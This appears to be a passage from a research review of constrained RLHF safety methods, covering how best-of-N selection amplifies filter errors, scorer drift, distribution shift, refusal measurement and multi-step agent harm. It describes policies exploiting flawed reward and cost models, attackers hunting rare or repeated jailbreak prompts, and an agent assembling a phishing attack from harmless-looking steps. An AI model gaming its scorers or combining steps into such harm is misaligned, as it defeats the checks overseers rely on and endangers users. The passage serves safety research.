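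The filter's average accuracy doesn't determine how often this happens. If 1 percent of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response, the chance that the system returns one of them after drawing N samples is at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63 percent for 100 samples and 99 percent for 500. In a simulation, 1 percent of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and their reward estimates were much noisier than those of safe candidates. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3 percent with one sample to 99.96 percent with 8,192.

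The effect was smaller in a language model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with Safe RLHF's reward model. A separate classifier judged 9.1 percent of the returned responses unsafe with one sample and 13.4 percent with 256. When they kept the same responses and filter but used a newer reward model from Skywork, the rate at 256 samples fell to 6.8 percent.

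The difference came from how the two reward models ranked safe and unsafe responses that had passed the filter. Safe RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, so its reward model may well score a harmful answer higher than a refusal. This suggests developers should check the reward model as well as the cost model, especially on harmful responses that the cost model fails to flag.

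Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection rule, which limits how far the system can favor high-reward responses over others that pass the filter. This caps safety hacking at a level that doesn't grow with N, but the rule can't separate safe from unsafe responses among those that pass. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, 8.7 percent of the responses the rule selected were unsafe, compared with 6.8 percent when the system took the highest-reward response.

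### Keeping the scorer accurate as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to label responses from the newly trained policy and retrain the cost model on them, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of Safe RLHF. The labeled sample has to include responses that the cost model scores as safe, because the harmful responses it misses are among them.

Developers can also keep the policy close to text that the reward model has seen. To reduce overoptimization, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses. During reinforcement learning, their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that this data would not support and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. Response quality, as measured by a larger reward model, kept rising even when the policy moved far from its starting point. With an ordinary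 KL penalty, quality began to fall after smaller changes. But the experiments used a helpfulness score, not a safety score. The method may not help with unfamiliar prompts, for which the training data may contain no suitable response, and it can't correct a reward model that is wrong about familiar text.

Another approach is to make the scorer pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give lower scores to responses it overrates, using a policy trained to find them. Too much pessimism makes the policy avoid good responses too. A pessimistic cost model would assign higher costs when its estimates are uncertain, which could lead to over-refusal. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* instead trains against the worst score function in a chosen set, which protects against errors only if the set includes the true score function. Its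 language model experiment tested whether training converged, not whether the model became safer.

### New prompts and hostile users

A passing result can also become outdated. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that language changes and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

How much the harm rate can rise depends on how much the prompts change. If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. For example, an upper bound of 0.91 percent becomes 9.1 percent if prompts can be up to ten times as common in use. If users send prompts that the test could never have included, the test gives no bound.

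Hostile users look for the rare prompts that produce harmful answers. Suppose one way of phrasing a request always produces a harmful answer but accounts for only one prompt in 1,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a user who discovers it can succeed every time. An attacker can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. If a prompt produces harm 1 percent of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

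There are few tests of constrained models on unfamiliar prompts. Han's repaired model stayed within its limit on harmful help for text attacks but exceeded it on image-based attacks, which were left out of training. GPT-4 compared responses from Llama3.2-3B trained with HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF's responses on 83 prompts covering eight kinds of harm. HC-RLHF won 23 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 46, so its lead could be due to chance.

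A test on new prompts should measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned, without a constraint, on examples of psychologically informed refusals. On XSTest, it refused only 3.6 percent of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, down from 13.2 percent before the training. But it refused only 17.0 percent of the unsafe prompts, down from 59.0 percent. Someone who measured only over-refusal would see a clear improvement and miss that the model had become much more willing to comply with unsafe requests outside its training data.

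*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern across models. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9 percent of safe prompts and 81.3 percent of unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL had the highest refusal rate on both. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit shows that this trade-off is not universal, so a developer has to measure both rates to know whether it applies.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports separate refusal rates for 1,539 held-out prompts that the model should refuse and 1,539 paired prompts that it should answer. It also discloses that its evaluation code counted any judge output without the expected refusal wording as a non-refusal, and did not record how often this happened. Any refusals miscounted this way make over-refusal look lower than it is and make the model look less safe on the prompts it should refuse.

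### Harm spread over many steps

Most of the methods described so far score one response to one prompt, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task. Suppose each action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, independently of the others. A task with 500 actions then has a 39 percent chance of causing harm at least once, even though the average chance of harm per action meets a limit of 1 percent.

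Harm can also result from a combination of actions that each look safe. An agent might collect employees' email addresses, write a password-reset notice and build a login page. A cost model that scores these actions separately could give each a low score even if together they make up a phishing attack. Lowering the bound would not solve this problem, because no single score reflects the harm.

The original constrained Markov decision process can limit the expected total cost of a task. Because this limit applies to an average, a few tasks can still cause severe harm when the model meets it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, distinguishes this kind of limit from a bound on the probability of an event and from a rule that applies to every step or task.

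For agents, the scorer therefore needs the full record of a task, and the developer needs to choose a limit for the whole task. The test sample then consists of tasks. A thousand actions from ten tasks provide far less evidence than a thousand separate tasks, because actions within one task depend on one another. Labels also become more expensive, because people have to judge much longer records.

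Wachi and colleagues suggest that agents that repeatedly use scores to choose their next step could amplify a filter's errors more than sampling complete responses does, though their theory doesn't cover this case. Even a score for the whole task misses any hazard that its designers left out. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that a simulation can't reveal such omissions if it measures only the costs already defined, so developers also need to look for harm outside those categories, for example by having people review what agents actually did.
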